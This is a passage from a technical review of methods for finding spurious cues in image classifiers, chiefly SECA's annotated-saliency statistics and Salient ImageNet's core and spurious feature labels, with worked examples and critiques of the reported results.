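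A permutation test accounts for the overlap. The auditor shuffles the predicted labels among the images, repeats the entire search, including selecting pairs, and records the highest V. After 1,000 shuffles, the auditor keeps only concepts whose original V exceeds the highest V in at least 95% of the shuffled searches. Shuffling breaks any link between the concepts and the labels but preserves the relationships between concepts. The test requires only computing time and also works for rules and trees.

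Shuffling can also deal with repeated subjects. The chi-square test assumes that the images are independent, but Soilis noticed that the pedestrian dataset contains several pictures of some people. If ten pictures of one woman all show a red bag, the test counts them as ten observations, although they are closer to one. *DXSP* has a similar problem, with three observations from each pair of people, and solves it by shuffling the labels of whole pairs 10,000 times. An auditor could shuffle labels by person in the same way if the classifier gives all the pictures of a person the same label. Otherwise, the auditor could simply keep one picture of each person.

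The most convincing check is to explore one set of images and test the resulting hypotheses on another. Splitting 300 annotated images in half requires no extra annotation but makes weaker concepts harder to detect. If there are only a few hypotheses, annotators could instead look for just those concepts in new images, which should take less time than describing every highlighted region again.

### Why an association does not establish a cause

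Even a true association between "flash light" and "ambulance" doesn't show that the light caused the prediction, because the classifier may respond to something else that tends to appear with flash lights. Suppose annotators named an orange stripe in 120 ambulance images and 20 van images, and every image with a flash light also had a stripe. Of the images with a stripe, 90 of the 120 ambulance images and 15 of the 20 van images have a flash light. That is 75% for both classes, so the V for "flash light" among images with a stripe is 0.

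The flash light still has a V of 0.52 in the full table, with the same 90 and 15 images as before. But once the auditor knows whether an image has the stripe, the light provides no more information about the label. A classifier that used only the stripe could produce these numbers if the maps also highlighted the lights by mistake. The auditor can look for such cases by repeating the test separately among images with and without each of the other strong concepts.

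This check works only for concepts in the table. If the classifier relies on the tint of the photographs and nobody named tint as a concept, the auditor can't compare images with the same tint. The check also needs images where the two concepts occur separately. In the example, no image has a flash light without a stripe, so the table can't show how the classifier would label one.

Annotators may also describe a real cue in the wrong terms. Soilis reports that the maps for pedestrians sometimes highlighted only part of a person's hair. The annotators wrote "long" or "short", and these words were strongly associated with the predicted labels. But Soilis points out that the network might have responded to something other than hair length, such as dark pixels beside the neck, which are more common in pictures of people with long hair.

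Annotators name only what the maps highlight, so a concept with a high V is still a better candidate for a cause than one from a table of everything visible in the pictures. Testing whether the flash light matters requires removing it from the pictures and seeing whether the predictions change.

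## Tests on models with planted biases

An auditor who finds with SECA that a classifier relies on flash lights cannot check the result, because nobody knows which concepts an ordinary network has learned to use. Researchers who test such methods therefore often plant a bias. They tie a cue to one class in the training pictures, so that a network can tell the classes apart by that cue alone, and then see whether the method detects it. Kim and colleagues, for example, wrote class names into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Soilis considered an existing benchmark by Yang and Kim, but it tests only single concepts, and SECA is also meant to find combinations and absences of concepts. Balayn and colleagues therefore designed their own tests.

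### The networks and what they learned

The tests cover three classification tasks. In the pedestrian task, the network labels people in 49,000 street photographs as female or male. The fish task has 4,500 pictures of lobsters, great white sharks and tench, and the vehicle task has 3,000 pictures of ambulances and moving vans. Most tests used the Inception V3 network, which had already learned to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

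The researchers wrote text stamps into the pedestrian pictures in four ways, D1 to D4, and trained a network on each version. For another version, D5.2, they left the pictures unaltered but selected only men photographed from the front and women from behind. For the fish and vehicle pictures, which had no planted bias, they compared the original 1,000-class network with a copy fine-tuned (trained further) on only the two or three classes in the task. They expected the copy to rely more on backgrounds, such as the water around the sharks.

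These tests make sense only if the networks learned the planted cues. Balayn and colleagues infer this from training accuracies close to 100%. This is weak evidence, because networks can also memorise their training pictures, as they did when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels. Soilis provides better evidence. The networks trained on stamped pictures labelled at least 98.98% of new stamped pictures correctly, compared with 76.25% for a network trained and tested on pictures without stamps. Memorising doesn't help with new pictures, and a gain this large most likely came from the stamps.

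High accuracy doesn't show which part of a stamp a network used. A more direct check would be to swap the stamps between classes and see whether the predictions change. The evidence is weaker for the fine-tuned fish network, which reached 97.56% accuracy, compared with 88% for the original. The fine-tuned network had only three possible labels instead of 1,000, so its accuracy could have improved without it relying any more on plates or water.

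### Text stamps

| Test | Stamp on female images | Stamp on male images | Some of the concepts found (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | date | date and time | hour 0.93, NOT hour 0.93, hour AND minute 0.90 |
| D2 | white date | yellow date | yellow-year 0.96, yellow 0.94, white 0.83 |
| D3 | date, or date, time and city | date and time, or date and city | NOT city AND NOT minute 0.50, city AND NOT hour 0.46, city AND hour 0.45 |
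| D4 | white date, or yellow date and time | yellow date, or white date and time | yellow-hour 0.60, white-minute 0.53, white-hour 0.52 |

In D1, a perfect table would give "hour" a score of 1. Its actual score was 0.93, so if annotators never named it in a female image, they named it in about 93% of the male ones. SECA therefore recovered nearly all of the cue.

Balayn and colleagues write that "hour" goes with the female class, but this is probably a mistake. By their own description, the times were on the male images, and Soilis also reports that "hour" goes with the male class. The paper may make a similar mistake when it associates stripes without a light with vans (0.44), since "stripe" alone was the concept most closely associated with ambulances (0.50). Such mistakes are easy to make because V doesn't show which class a concept goes with.

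The annotators' choice of words also helped SECA in D1. They divided the stamps into day, month, year, hour and minute. If they had written "text" for every stamp, the table would have had the same label for both classes and would not have distinguished dates from times. The annotators were two of the researchers, each working alone on a given set of pictures. They knew what they had planted, and someone who didn't might well have written "text".

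D2 should be the easiest test, and SECA found both colours. But Soilis's list of the ten highest scores also includes "shirt", at 0.62. If the network gave each label to half the images, a concept with that score must appear in at least 55 percentage points more of the images in one class than in the other. Shirts were not a planted bias, and the stamp alone is enough to predict the class. Perhaps the maps spread over the clothes when there was no yellow text. An auditor who knew nothing about the stamps would probably have taken "shirt" for a real cue.

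The thesis and the paper give the same scores for the stamps, so both seem to describe the same annotations. But the paper's table of examples leaves out "shirt", and Balayn and colleagues state that possibly irrelevant concepts always scored below 0.2, which is one of their reasons for the 0.2 cut-off. A threshold chosen after looking at the noise will seem to work on the same data, and "shirt" suggests that this one fails even there. "Coat", their example of noise in D3, scored 0.19, just below the cut-off.

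### Cues that only a combination reveals

In D4, neither the colour nor the type of stamp gives away the class. Suppose that 200 test images contain each variant equally often:

| Stamp | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| White date | 50 | 0 |
| Yellow date and time | 50 | 0 |
| Yellow date | 0 | 50 |
| White date and time | 0 | 50 |

Yellow text appears on 50 female and 50 male images, and so does a time. Both "yellow" and "hour" therefore have a V of 0. But a yellow time appears on 50 female images and no male ones. If colour and time had nothing to do with the label, each class would have 25 images with a yellow time and 75 without, so

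χ² = 2 · 25²/25 + 2 · 25²/75 ≈ 66.7 and V = √(66.7 / 200) ≈ 0.58.

A concept that covers only half of one class cannot score higher. The reported 0.60 for "yellow-hour" matches 53 yellow times among 100 female images, and Soilis drew the 200 test images at random, so a few more than half is unsurprising. The 0.52 for "white-hour" corresponds to about 43 of 100 male images. The maps or the annotator may have missed some white times, or the sample may have had fewer of them.

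SECA can find this cue because its table has a column for every pair of entity type and attribute, whether or not either part is significant. But the output also gives "yellow-day AND yellow-year" a score of 0.37. A yellow day and year appear on half the images of each class, so the score should be 0. The maps probably highlighted the date mainly where no time appeared next to it. The score may accurately reflect where the network looked, but an auditor would wrongly conclude that yellow dates are more common in one class.

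D3 is harder for the exploratory search that Balayn and colleagues describe, because the search builds AND columns only from concepts that are significant on their own. In D3, a city name appears on half the images of each class, and so does a time. Neither concept should be significant on its own, yet "city AND hour" appears in the results.

The companion web page by Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) has an abstract and links to the code and results, but no explanation of how they found the combination. The explanation is probably in the thesis. Soilis added columns for pairs of concepts before running any significance tests, and added negations for D3. The software could then test "city AND hour" whether or not either concept was significant on its own. Without NOT, Soilis found only the variants with a city name. Soilis needed "NOT city AND NOT minute" for the female images that had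 only a date, and "minute AND NOT city" (0.42) for the male images that had a date and time.

"City" or "hour" may have passed the significance test after all, because the maps treated the two classes differently. Every image with a city name also shows a day, so "city AND day" should score 0. Soilis lists it at 0.45, the score it would get if annotators had named both in about a third of the images of one class and in none of the other. A chance difference like this could have made one part significant and let the published search find the right combination, but an auditor can't count on it.

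Rule mining doesn't have this problem, because it selects concepts by how often they occur. When the variants are equally common, "city AND hour → female" has a support of 0.25, a confidence of 1 and a lift of 2, which is the maximum. Soilis reports that statistical tests, rules and decision trees each found the planted cues in all four versions. An auditor who relies on the statistical tests should test every pair of concepts and correct for the larger number of tests.

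### Orientation and backgrounds

In D5.2, SECA linked "hair" (0.71) and "black-hair" (0.69) to the female label, and "neck" (0.61) and "cheek" (0.48) to the male label. This fits the planted bias, since the women had their backs to the camera. In the ordinary pedestrian pictures, "hair" on its own was not significant, and the leading concepts were long hair for women and short hair for men.

"Cheek" is weak evidence of what the network used. Only the men's faces were visible, so a table of everything in the photographs would also have linked cheeks to men, even if the network had ignored them. The same is true of the hours in D1 and the colours in D2. "Hair" is better evidence, because most men photographed from the front presumably have visible hair too. For "hair" to score 0.71, the maps must have highlighted it much more often in the women's pictures, so the result depends on more than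 what the photographs contain.

A stronger test would include a cue that the network doesn't use. For example, the researchers could have shown stamped pictures to the network whose pedestrian training included no stamps. Any association between "hour" and its predictions beyond what its accuracy explains would then be hard to attribute to that training. More simply, they could have annotated that network's maps and checked how often "hour" appeared. If annotators had named it about as often as in D1, the maps would have been highlighting text because of its sharp edges. Without such a control, the stamp tests show that SECA can report a cue the network uses, but not that it leaves out cues the network doesn't use.

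The fish task comes closer to a control, because two networks classify the same kind of pictures:

| Concept | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Lobster claw | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Tench body | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Water | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Face | not listed | 0.65 |
| Grass | not listed | 0.58 |
| Trees | not listed | 0.47 |
| Plate | 0.31 (as "white-plate") | 0.35 |

Balayn and colleagues say that SECA identified the background concepts, including water and plates, as relevant for the fine-tuned network but not for the original. Their table contradicts this for water and plates, which scored well above 0.2 in both networks and only slightly higher in the fine-tuned one. The networks differ more clearly on faces, grass and trees, but the table skips many ranks, so an unlisted concept may still have been significant.

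The original network may well use water too, because it learned from ImageNet photographs in which sharks swim in the sea. A high score for water in that network therefore isn't necessarily an error, but the network can't serve as an unbiased standard. If SECA reports water for both networks, nobody can tell whether both use it or the maps highlight it even when a network doesn't.

In the vehicle task, the researchers expected fine-tuning to shift the network towards backgrounds, but the fine-tuned network's leading concepts were "light" (0.61) and "blue-light" (0.53), which are parts of an ambulance. "Cross" scored 0.39 and "road" only 0.32. In the original network, "stripe" came first with 0.50. Perhaps fine-tuning taught the network to recognise ambulances by more sensible features, or perhaps it did learn backgrounds and the maps failed to show them. The results can't show which explanation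 is right, because nobody planted a cue in this task.

The researchers also ran SECA on VGG-16 with the fish pictures, to see whether the method could tell two networks apart. Seven of the ten highest-scoring concepts were the same as for Inception V3, but in a different order. "Shark head" scored 0.80 and entered the top ten for VGG-16, while "tench head" fell from tenth place to 17th and "grey-shark fin" from ninth to 19th. These are changes in rank, so the researchers overstate the result when they say that Inception V3 uses shark fins and tench heads and VGG-16 does not. The change in output between networks is encouraging, but there is no independent record of what either network uses.

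### The comparison with ACE

Balayn and colleagues compared SECA with ACE, which groups image segments automatically. They did not compare it with TCAV, because TCAV needs a person to supply the concepts. The table below gives some of the leading results. SECA's results are reported as Cramér's V and ACE's as TCAV scores, so only the concepts can be compared directly.

| Task | SECA | ACE |
|---|---|---|
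| Pedestrians, ordinary pictures | long hair, short hair (0.4–0.6) | grey sidewalk, brown hair or background, white shirt or background (0.97–1) |
| Fish, original | lobster claw 0.90, tench body 0.86, shark body 0.82 | orange lobster 1, grey shirt or tench 0.96, white dish 0.86 |
| Fish, fine-tuned | tench body 0.90, lobster claw 0.83, water 0.70 | white or light grey 0.99, white or beige 0.90 |
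| Vehicles, original | stripe 0.50, orange 0.38 | black bumper 1, orange or red 1, black chassis 0.69 |
| Vehicles, fine-tuned | light 0.61, blue light 0.53, cross 0.39 | letters 0.98, black chassis 0.98, white background 0.91 |

SECA's list is more useful to someone who wants to change the training data. "White or light grey" could refer to plates, faces or hands, so it doesn't tell a developer which new pictures to collect. For the pedestrians with the orientation bias, ACE's groups were mostly grey and white, and only "light-brown skin" pointed to the men's faces. Some of ACE's colours were also common in both classes. In the ordinary pictures, annotators named grey in 59% of the female images and 68% of the male ones, so it does little to separate them.

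The researchers blame ACE's clustering, which seems to group segments by colour more easily than by object. Soilis suggests another cause for the pedestrians, which is that many of the fine-tuned network's weights were zero, perhaps because two classes need only a small part of a network built for 1,000. This may have left ACE with less information. Later researchers have also criticised this type of method. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) calls ACE's results on understandability promising, but notes that ACE has to fill in the area around each segment before the network can process it. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues object to methods that cut up pictures without regard to the network's activations, because this can produce noisy concepts.

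Even so, the comparison favours SECA in several ways. Trained people spent hours describing pictures for SECA, while SECA's own developers named ACE's patches afterwards. They kept a concept only if they could recognise it in at least five of a group's ten example patches, whereas Soilis had required three in the thesis. Soilis also ran ACE with the minimum settings that ACE's developers recommend. The paper reports results for the stamps, where the right answer is known best, only for SECA.

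According to Soilis, all eight of ACE's groups for the shark class had a TCAV score of 1 but a p-value of 0.066, above the 0.05 threshold. Soilis reported them anyway, with a warning. The paper lists very similar shark concepts, although it claims to have kept only groups with p-values below 0.05. The researchers may have run ACE again. If they didn't, including these concepts worked in ACE's favour, because it should have had no results for sharks.

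The paper also underrates some of ACE's output by ranking the groups from the highest TCAV score to the lowest. For "moving van", orange or red letters came last with a score of 0.01. A push towards such letters almost never raised the "moving van" score, so they apparently counted strongly against that label. This result is close to what SECA expresses with NOT, although Balayn and colleagues argue that ACE can't identify absences. ACE still can't evaluate combinations, such as a stripe together with the side of a vehicle, which SECA associated with ambulances.

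### How many images SECA needs

To find out how many images people have to annotate, the researchers annotated 800 for each task. They ran SECA on 400 of these as a reference and compared the results with those from smaller samples, starting at 20 images and increasing in steps of ten. They repeated this ten times. Recall and precision here compare a sample's concepts with those of the reference. The errors for 100 and 200 images come from Soilis, and the other figures come from the paper.

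| Images | Recall, V above 0.4 | Recall, V above 0.2 | Precision | Mean error in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | close to 1 | not given | 0.93 to 1 | below 0.10 |
| 200 | close to 1 | at least 0.9 | 0.93 | below 0.05 |
| 300 | close to 1 | close to 1 | 0.90 | 0.026 |

Concepts below 0.2 were unreliable even with 400 images. Precision falls as the sample grows because more of these weak associations become significant, and many of them differ from one sample to the next. In the thesis, overall recall with 400 images was only about 0.6 for the pedestrian task and 0.8 for the other tasks, because weak concepts count as much as strong ones.

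Soilis also gives a lower precision, about 0.7 for the pedestrians and 0.8 for the other tasks. The paper says the samples came from the 400 images outside the reference set, but the thesis says they came from all 800. Samples that overlap with the reference set should agree with it better, so this difference can't explain the thesis's lower figures. The figure of 0.9 is probably optimistic.

The three tasks needed similar numbers, although the researchers had expected the pictures' variety and the number of classes to make a large difference. Soilis thinks several factors cancelled out. For example, the vehicle pictures contained more kinds of object than the pedestrian ones, but the same objects also occurred together more often.

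Annotating 300 images took one trained person three to five hours, far less than the 42 hours of paid crowd work. But the recall and precision figures measure only how consistent SECA's results are when the same person annotates more images. They don't apply directly to crowd workers, whose concepts matched the researchers' much less closely.

### More classes and independent checks

All the tests had two or three classes, and the number of classes affects the scores as well as the cost. Suppose annotators name a cue in 50% of the images of one class and 5% of the images of every other class. If all classes are equally large, V is 0.50 with two classes, 0.46 with ten and just under 0.20 with 100. The classifier treats the cue the same way in each case, but with 100 classes SECA would discard it because V falls below the cut-off. An auditor can avoid this by comparing the class of interest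 with an equally large sample from all the others, which brings V back to 0.50.

This would also limit the annotation work. At 100 images per class, as in the fish task, an audit of all 1,000 ImageNet classes would require 100,000 annotated images. With three crowd workers per image, working at the pace of the fish experiment, that would take about 14,000 hours of work. Soilis expects each audit to need more images as the number of classes grows, because a concept's appearances are spread over more classes.

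The thesis supplies many details that the paper leaves out, but it isn't an independent replication. Soilis wrote it under the supervision of Balayn and Bozzon, who also co-wrote the paper, and both works largely report the same experiments. The code is public. Ecosyste.ms' *seca* page, which indexes one copy of it, shows no stars or forks, but this is weak evidence about reuse because people can download code without starring or forking it.

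Other researchers can repeat the statistics or try a different cut-off with the public image sets in *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models*. The description of these sets doesn't mention the stamped pictures, but those are easy to recreate. A new test should use annotators who don't know about the stamps, to see whether they still distinguish a date from a time or just write "text".

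## Labelling a network's internal features

SECA is hard to scale up because people have to look at every image, which would take about 14,000 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. People can avoid most of this work by labelling parts of the network instead. If a unit responds to water, people can find that out from a handful of pictures, and software can then use the unit's activation to locate water in thousands of others.

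In *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process* (2019), Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi labelled the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. An annotator first looked at pictures that strongly activated each channel and described the channel in free text (open annotation). The next step was to merge labels that meant the same thing, split labels that covered different things, and add missing ones (label organisation). The annotator then went through the channels again and gave each one every label that applied from the new list (closed annotation). The last two steps could be repeated to refine the labels. An annotator who returns to the pictures would avoid the mistake SECA's software made when it grouped a lobster's antenna with network equipment.

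Of the five channels most often active for ambulances, two responded to white with red or orange, two to tyres and one to windows. But a label that suits one class may not suit another. Two channels labelled "rubber tires" or "rounded (shape)" were active for a cassette player, perhaps because of its round speakers, but workers who read the labels didn't connect them with cassette players.

Kuwajima and colleagues collected 12,800 judgements of channel descriptions for 320 pictures. Workers agreed 75% of the time that the description fitted the picture, and 70% of the time that it fitted the predicted class. These figures are hard to interpret without equivalent figures for randomly chosen channels, because a label such as "animals, furs or brown" fits many pictures.

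### Core or spurious

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) reduced the labels to two categories, core and spurious. A core feature, such as a bird's head, is always part of the object. A spurious feature, such as the fingers in pictures of the class "band aid", tends to occur with the object but isn't part of it.

The units came from a ResNet-50, a widely used type of network, that had undergone adversarial training. This training alters each picture slightly, in the way that most increases the network's error, and teaches the network to classify the altered picture correctly. Such networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs, but earlier research had found that their units often correspond to things people can recognise.

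The layer just before the class scores has 2,048 units, which Singla and Feizi call neural features. The score for class i is a weighted sum of their activations plus a constant. The average contribution of neural feature j, which they call its importance, is therefore

IV(i, j) = r̄_j(i) · w_ij,

where r̄_j(i) is the feature's mean activation over the training images that the network assigns to class i, and w_ij is its weight in that class's score. Suppose a feature that responds to red crosses has a mean activation of 2.0 on ambulance pictures and a weight of 0.3. Its importance is 0.6. A sky feature with a mean of 0.5 and a weight of 0.4 has an importance of 0.2 and ranks lower. For each class, workers judged the five features with the highest importance.

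Workers saw the five images that most activated the feature, chosen from those the network had assigned to the class. Each image came with a heatmap of the feature's neural activation map, which is the grid of values in the feature's channel, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and enlarged to the size of the image. Unlike an attribution map, it shows only where the feature was active.

A heatmap can cover two things at once, so workers also saw a "feature attack", a copy of the image that software had altered to increase the feature's activation. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the feature responded to the wires.

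Beside these pictures, workers saw the name and definition of the class, links to Wikipedia and three example photographs. They chose whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, rated their confidence and wrote a reason. Five workers judged each feature. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious.

In a pilot study, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. The final version of the question therefore asked what belongs to the object.

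Workers judged 1,160 features from 232 classes and found 160 of them (14%) spurious. In 93 classes at least one feature was spurious, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt" all five were. Singla and Feizi had chosen mainly classes on which networks did especially well or badly. But *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to the other 768 classes and found a similar share, with 468 of 3,840 features spurious (12%). Over all 1,000 classes, 630 of 5,000 features were spurious, and 357 classes had at least one.

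The workers earned 10 cents per answer and about 8 dollars an hour, so each answer took about 45 seconds. At that rate, five answers for each of 5,000 features would take about 310 hours and cost 2,500 dollars. SECA would take roughly 45 times as long, although the workers' answers give each feature only a category instead of a description.

A majority vote can also hide disagreement. One feature of the class "Alpine ibex" counts as spurious because three workers thought the heatmaps highlighted the mountain behind the animal, while two thought they highlighted the animal itself. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) describes a public website that displays every vote with the worker's reason, so an auditor can check how close a decision was. The paper also reports that 63.8% of the spurious features were core for some other class. For example, a feature that responds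 to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". An auditor therefore can't reuse a feature's category from one class for another, the way Kuwajima and colleagues reused their descriptions.

### From five images to hundreds

The labour saved depends on whether a feature responds to the same thing in images that nobody has looked at. For each feature, Singla and Feizi took the class's 65 training images with the highest activations, about 5% of the total. They showed workers the top five and bottom five of these and asked whether the heatmaps highlighted the same thing. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers said yes. This study didn't include the core features.

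Singla and colleagues ran a harder test on all 5,000 features, showing workers 15 of each feature's top 260 images. They validated 96.48% of the core features (4,216 of 4,370) and 86.83% of the spurious ones (547 of 630). Spurious features may have done worse because too few of the pictures contain the cue. Nearly every picture of a bird shows parts of the bird, but if only 10% show a branch, at least half of the top 260 have no branch to highlight. The maps are therefore less reliable for spurious features, which auditors usually care about more.

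According to the University of Maryland website for the dataset, each image has five masks, one for each labelled feature of its class. Each mask is a neural activation map, so it is soft and fairly coarse. In a ResNet-50, the map has only 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

### The noise test

With the masks, a researcher can disturb one region of a picture and see whether a network still classifies it correctly. Singla and Feizi add random noise in proportion to the mask:

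x′ = x + σ (z ⊙ m),

where x is the image, m the mask, z noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ the strength of the noise, usually 0.25. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so the noise is at full strength where the mask is 1 and absent where it is 0. Singla and Feizi decided against blacking out the region because networks haven't learned from pictures with black patches, and their errors might come from the patch itself.

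"Core accuracy" is a network's accuracy with noise on the spurious regions, so it has to rely on the core ones. "Spurious accuracy" is its accuracy with noise on the core regions. A network that recognises objects by their own parts should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

The class "drake" (a male duck) had the opposite pattern. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the 65 drake pictures correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points (27 pictures), compared with at most 4.6 points (three pictures) for noise on any of the core regions, such as the head.

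In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This criterion is lenient because a network can ignore one part of an object and still depend on the others. Across all the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks don't distinguish between the two.

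The test has an advantage over SECA's statistics because it changes the picture and measures the effect. SECA's tests did not settle whether the original ImageNet network used water to recognise great white sharks. Singla and colleagues added noise to a background feature of the same class and found that a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 46.2%. Although they tested a different network, their result makes it more plausible that ImageNet networks use the sea to recognise sharks.

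Still, the noise leaves the water visible, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show what would happen if the water were missing. Noise also changes a smooth surface more noticeably than a detailed one. Specks might look like gravel or reeds on calm water but would stand out less on feathers. Part of the drop for drakes could come from this difference.

Choosing the pictures with the highest activation can also affect the results. A neural feature's activation is the average over its grid, so these pictures tend to be ones in which the cue fills much of the frame. In the 65 pictures for the water feature, the duck is therefore probably smaller than usual. *Corner Cases* (2025), which cites the Salient ImageNet labels, used synthetic images with varied backgrounds, object sizes and positions, and found that size and position biases can affect how much a model relies on the background. The figures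 for "drake" may thus overstate how much the network depends on water in a typical picture.

### A revised test with a different result

Singla and colleagues found other faults in the original test. It measured core and spurious accuracy on different sets of pictures, the spurious masks were less reliable than the core ones, and the two kinds of mask could overlap. The revised version uses the same pictures for both measurements. Software combines the core masks of each picture, expands the result by 30 pixels in every direction, and treats everything outside it as spurious. The workers' spurious labels therefore no longer directly determine where the noise goes.

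A network that tolerates noise well will lose little accuracy in either case. To adjust for this, the researchers divide the gap between core accuracy (a_C) and spurious accuracy (a_S) by the largest gap possible for the same average accuracy ā:

RCS = (a_C − a_S) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)), with ā = (a_C + a_S) / 2.

They call the result relative core sensitivity (RCS). For a standard ResNet-50, the gap is 84.5% − 57.6% = 26.9 points. The average is 71.0%, which allows a gap of at most 57.9 points, so the RCS is 26.9 / 57.9 = 0.46. The table lists five of the 42 networks they tested.

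| Network | Accuracy without noise | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 93.4% | 81.4% | 0.47 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.2% | 91.2% | 82.3% | 0.33 |
| DeiT-B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 |

Singla and Feizi had also tested the first three types of network. In the revised test, noise on the core hurts all three much more than noise elsewhere, so they do distinguish between core and spurious regions. The revised test covers nearly all the classes, whereas the original measured core accuracy only on the 93 classes with a known spurious feature. The networks may actually do worse on those classes, but the original masks could also have produced the similar drops by spreading noise meant for the background over parts of the object.

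DeiT-B and the version of CLIP in the table are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them together. Transformers had an average RCS of 0.23, compared with 0.41 for convolutional networks, and Singla and colleagues concluded that transformers rely more on spurious features. DeiT-B is a poor example of this because it loses only 1.2 points when the noise covers everything outside the core. Its RCS is low mainly because noise on the core hardly affects it either.

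Wang and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the revised study, later criticised the noise test. They object that noisy pictures are artificial, that the results change with the strength of the noise, and that some networks, especially transformers, were trained on noisy pictures. They recommend comparing natural photographs instead. For each class, they rank the validation images by the average standardised activation of the spurious features, then compare a network's accuracy on the top ten and bottom ten. All 89 networks they tested did worse on the bottom ten, which show the least of the spurious cue.

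The two tests can give conflicting results for the same kind of network. CLIP learned from captioned pictures and can assign ImageNet classes without training on ImageNet labels. Used this way, its transformer versions had the lowest RCS in the noise test. In the test with natural photographs, CLIP did better on pictures without the cue than its accuracy on the other pictures would predict. The second result seems more relevant to ordinary use because it doesn't depend on how a network handles artificial noise. RCS alone is therefore not enough for an auditor to choose between two networks.

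### What two categories leave out

An auditor could use core and spurious labels to tell whether a classifier recognises ambulances by the cross or the blue sky, but not whether it uses the cross or the flash light, because both are parts of an ambulance and count as core. A classifier that recognised ambulances only by an orange stripe would also appear to behave correctly, but would fail on ambulances without one.

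The categories don't name the cue either. The great white shark's background feature is number 1697 in the dataset, and a person has to look at the pictures to see that it is probably the sea. The workers' written reasons contain words such as "mountain" and "legs", so software could reconcile them into names, as SECA does, without further annotation. *SpurLens* (2025), which tests models that process both images and text, instead starts by having a language model propose possible cues for each class, such as reeds or a fishing rod for "tench".

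A cue labelled "spurious" can help the network as well as mislead it. Singla and colleagues describe a picture where most of a matchstick is outside the frame and the network recognises it by the flame. In another picture, a cloudy sky apparently leads the network to mistake a fireboat for an airship. A developer has to decide for each class whether to remove the cue, for example by retraining with the masks.

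The importance formula limits which cues people see. It uses the mean activation, so it favours cues that appear in most pictures. Suppose a watermark feature has an activation of 3.0 in a fifth of the horse pictures and 0 in the rest, and a mane feature with the same weight has an activation of 1.0 in all of them. The watermark has the lower mean, 0.6, and may not rank in the top five, although it contributes three times as much as the mane wherever it appears. Features that count against a class have negative weights and rank at the bottom, so the method can't find what SECA expresses with NOT. It also doesn't compare classes, so a wheel feature could rank highly for both "ambulance" and "moving van".

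Five features per class are also too few for a thorough audit. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, and suggest looking further down the list. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses principal component analysis to find combinations of units that vary together across the pictures of a class, and has people label those combinations. It shows spurious features in three classes for which Salient ImageNet reports none. On Salient ImageNet's own network, the top five combinations were more diverse than the top five single units. To confirm that a cue matters, the researchers look for real photographs that contain the cue but not the object and check whether networks still predict the class.

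A class with five core features may still have a spurious one. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) found a more general problem in networks trained on pet photographs in which each species tended to appear against a particular background. The activation maps were concentrated on the animal, but the networks still depended strongly on the background.

### One network standing in for others

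SECA's attribution maps come from the classifier under audit, whereas Salient ImageNet's features come from a single adversarially trained network. Researchers use those features to evaluate other networks, but if another network relies on a cue that the original network ignores, annotators will not label that cue.

Wang and colleagues argue that the risk is small because networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts. For each pair of networks, they compared the accuracy gaps across the 357 classes with a spurious feature and found an average correlation of 0.69. This is fairly strong, but it means that one network's gaps account for only about half of the variation in another's.

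Some of the agreement may also come from the pictures themselves. In 15.7% of the classes, networks did worse when the cue was present, often because the picture also showed an object from another class. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on pictures with a prominent car body, presumably because the networks labelled them as cars. Any accurate network would make the same "mistake", whether or not it shared the others' shortcuts.

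The argument also applies only to networks that learned from the same data. A developer who has trained an ambulance classifier on private photographs can't assume it uses the shortcuts that networks learn from ImageNet. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the adversarially trained network's features and fitting only a new last layer to the developer's pictures, a step that takes minutes. On a set of bird pictures with a deliberate link between species and background, this method found features that responded to the backgrounds. But it can find only cues for which the ImageNet network already has a feature, and these may not include a hospital's scanner mark or a date stamp.

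This method, like SECA, has problems with cues that have no specific location in an image. Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss signals such as a person's gender or race, which a heatmap can't mark. Wang and colleagues partly overcome this by also looking at the pictures that activate a feature least. For a classifier of blond and brown hair, some heatmaps highlighted the face but didn't show what about it mattered. The pictures that activated the feature most and least showed people with different skin colours, which suggested that the network might associate brown skin with brown hair.

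## Segmentation and language models in place of annotators

Labelling a network's units takes less work than labelling its attribution maps, but people still do the labelling. Software could do it instead. A segmentation model, for example, divides a picture into regions and names each one. Balayn and colleagues decided against using one for SECA because the model available at the time labelled an ambulance "bus". Older segmentation models choose names from a fixed list, so if the list contains "bus" but not "ambulance" or "flash light", they can't label an ambulance or a flash light correctly.

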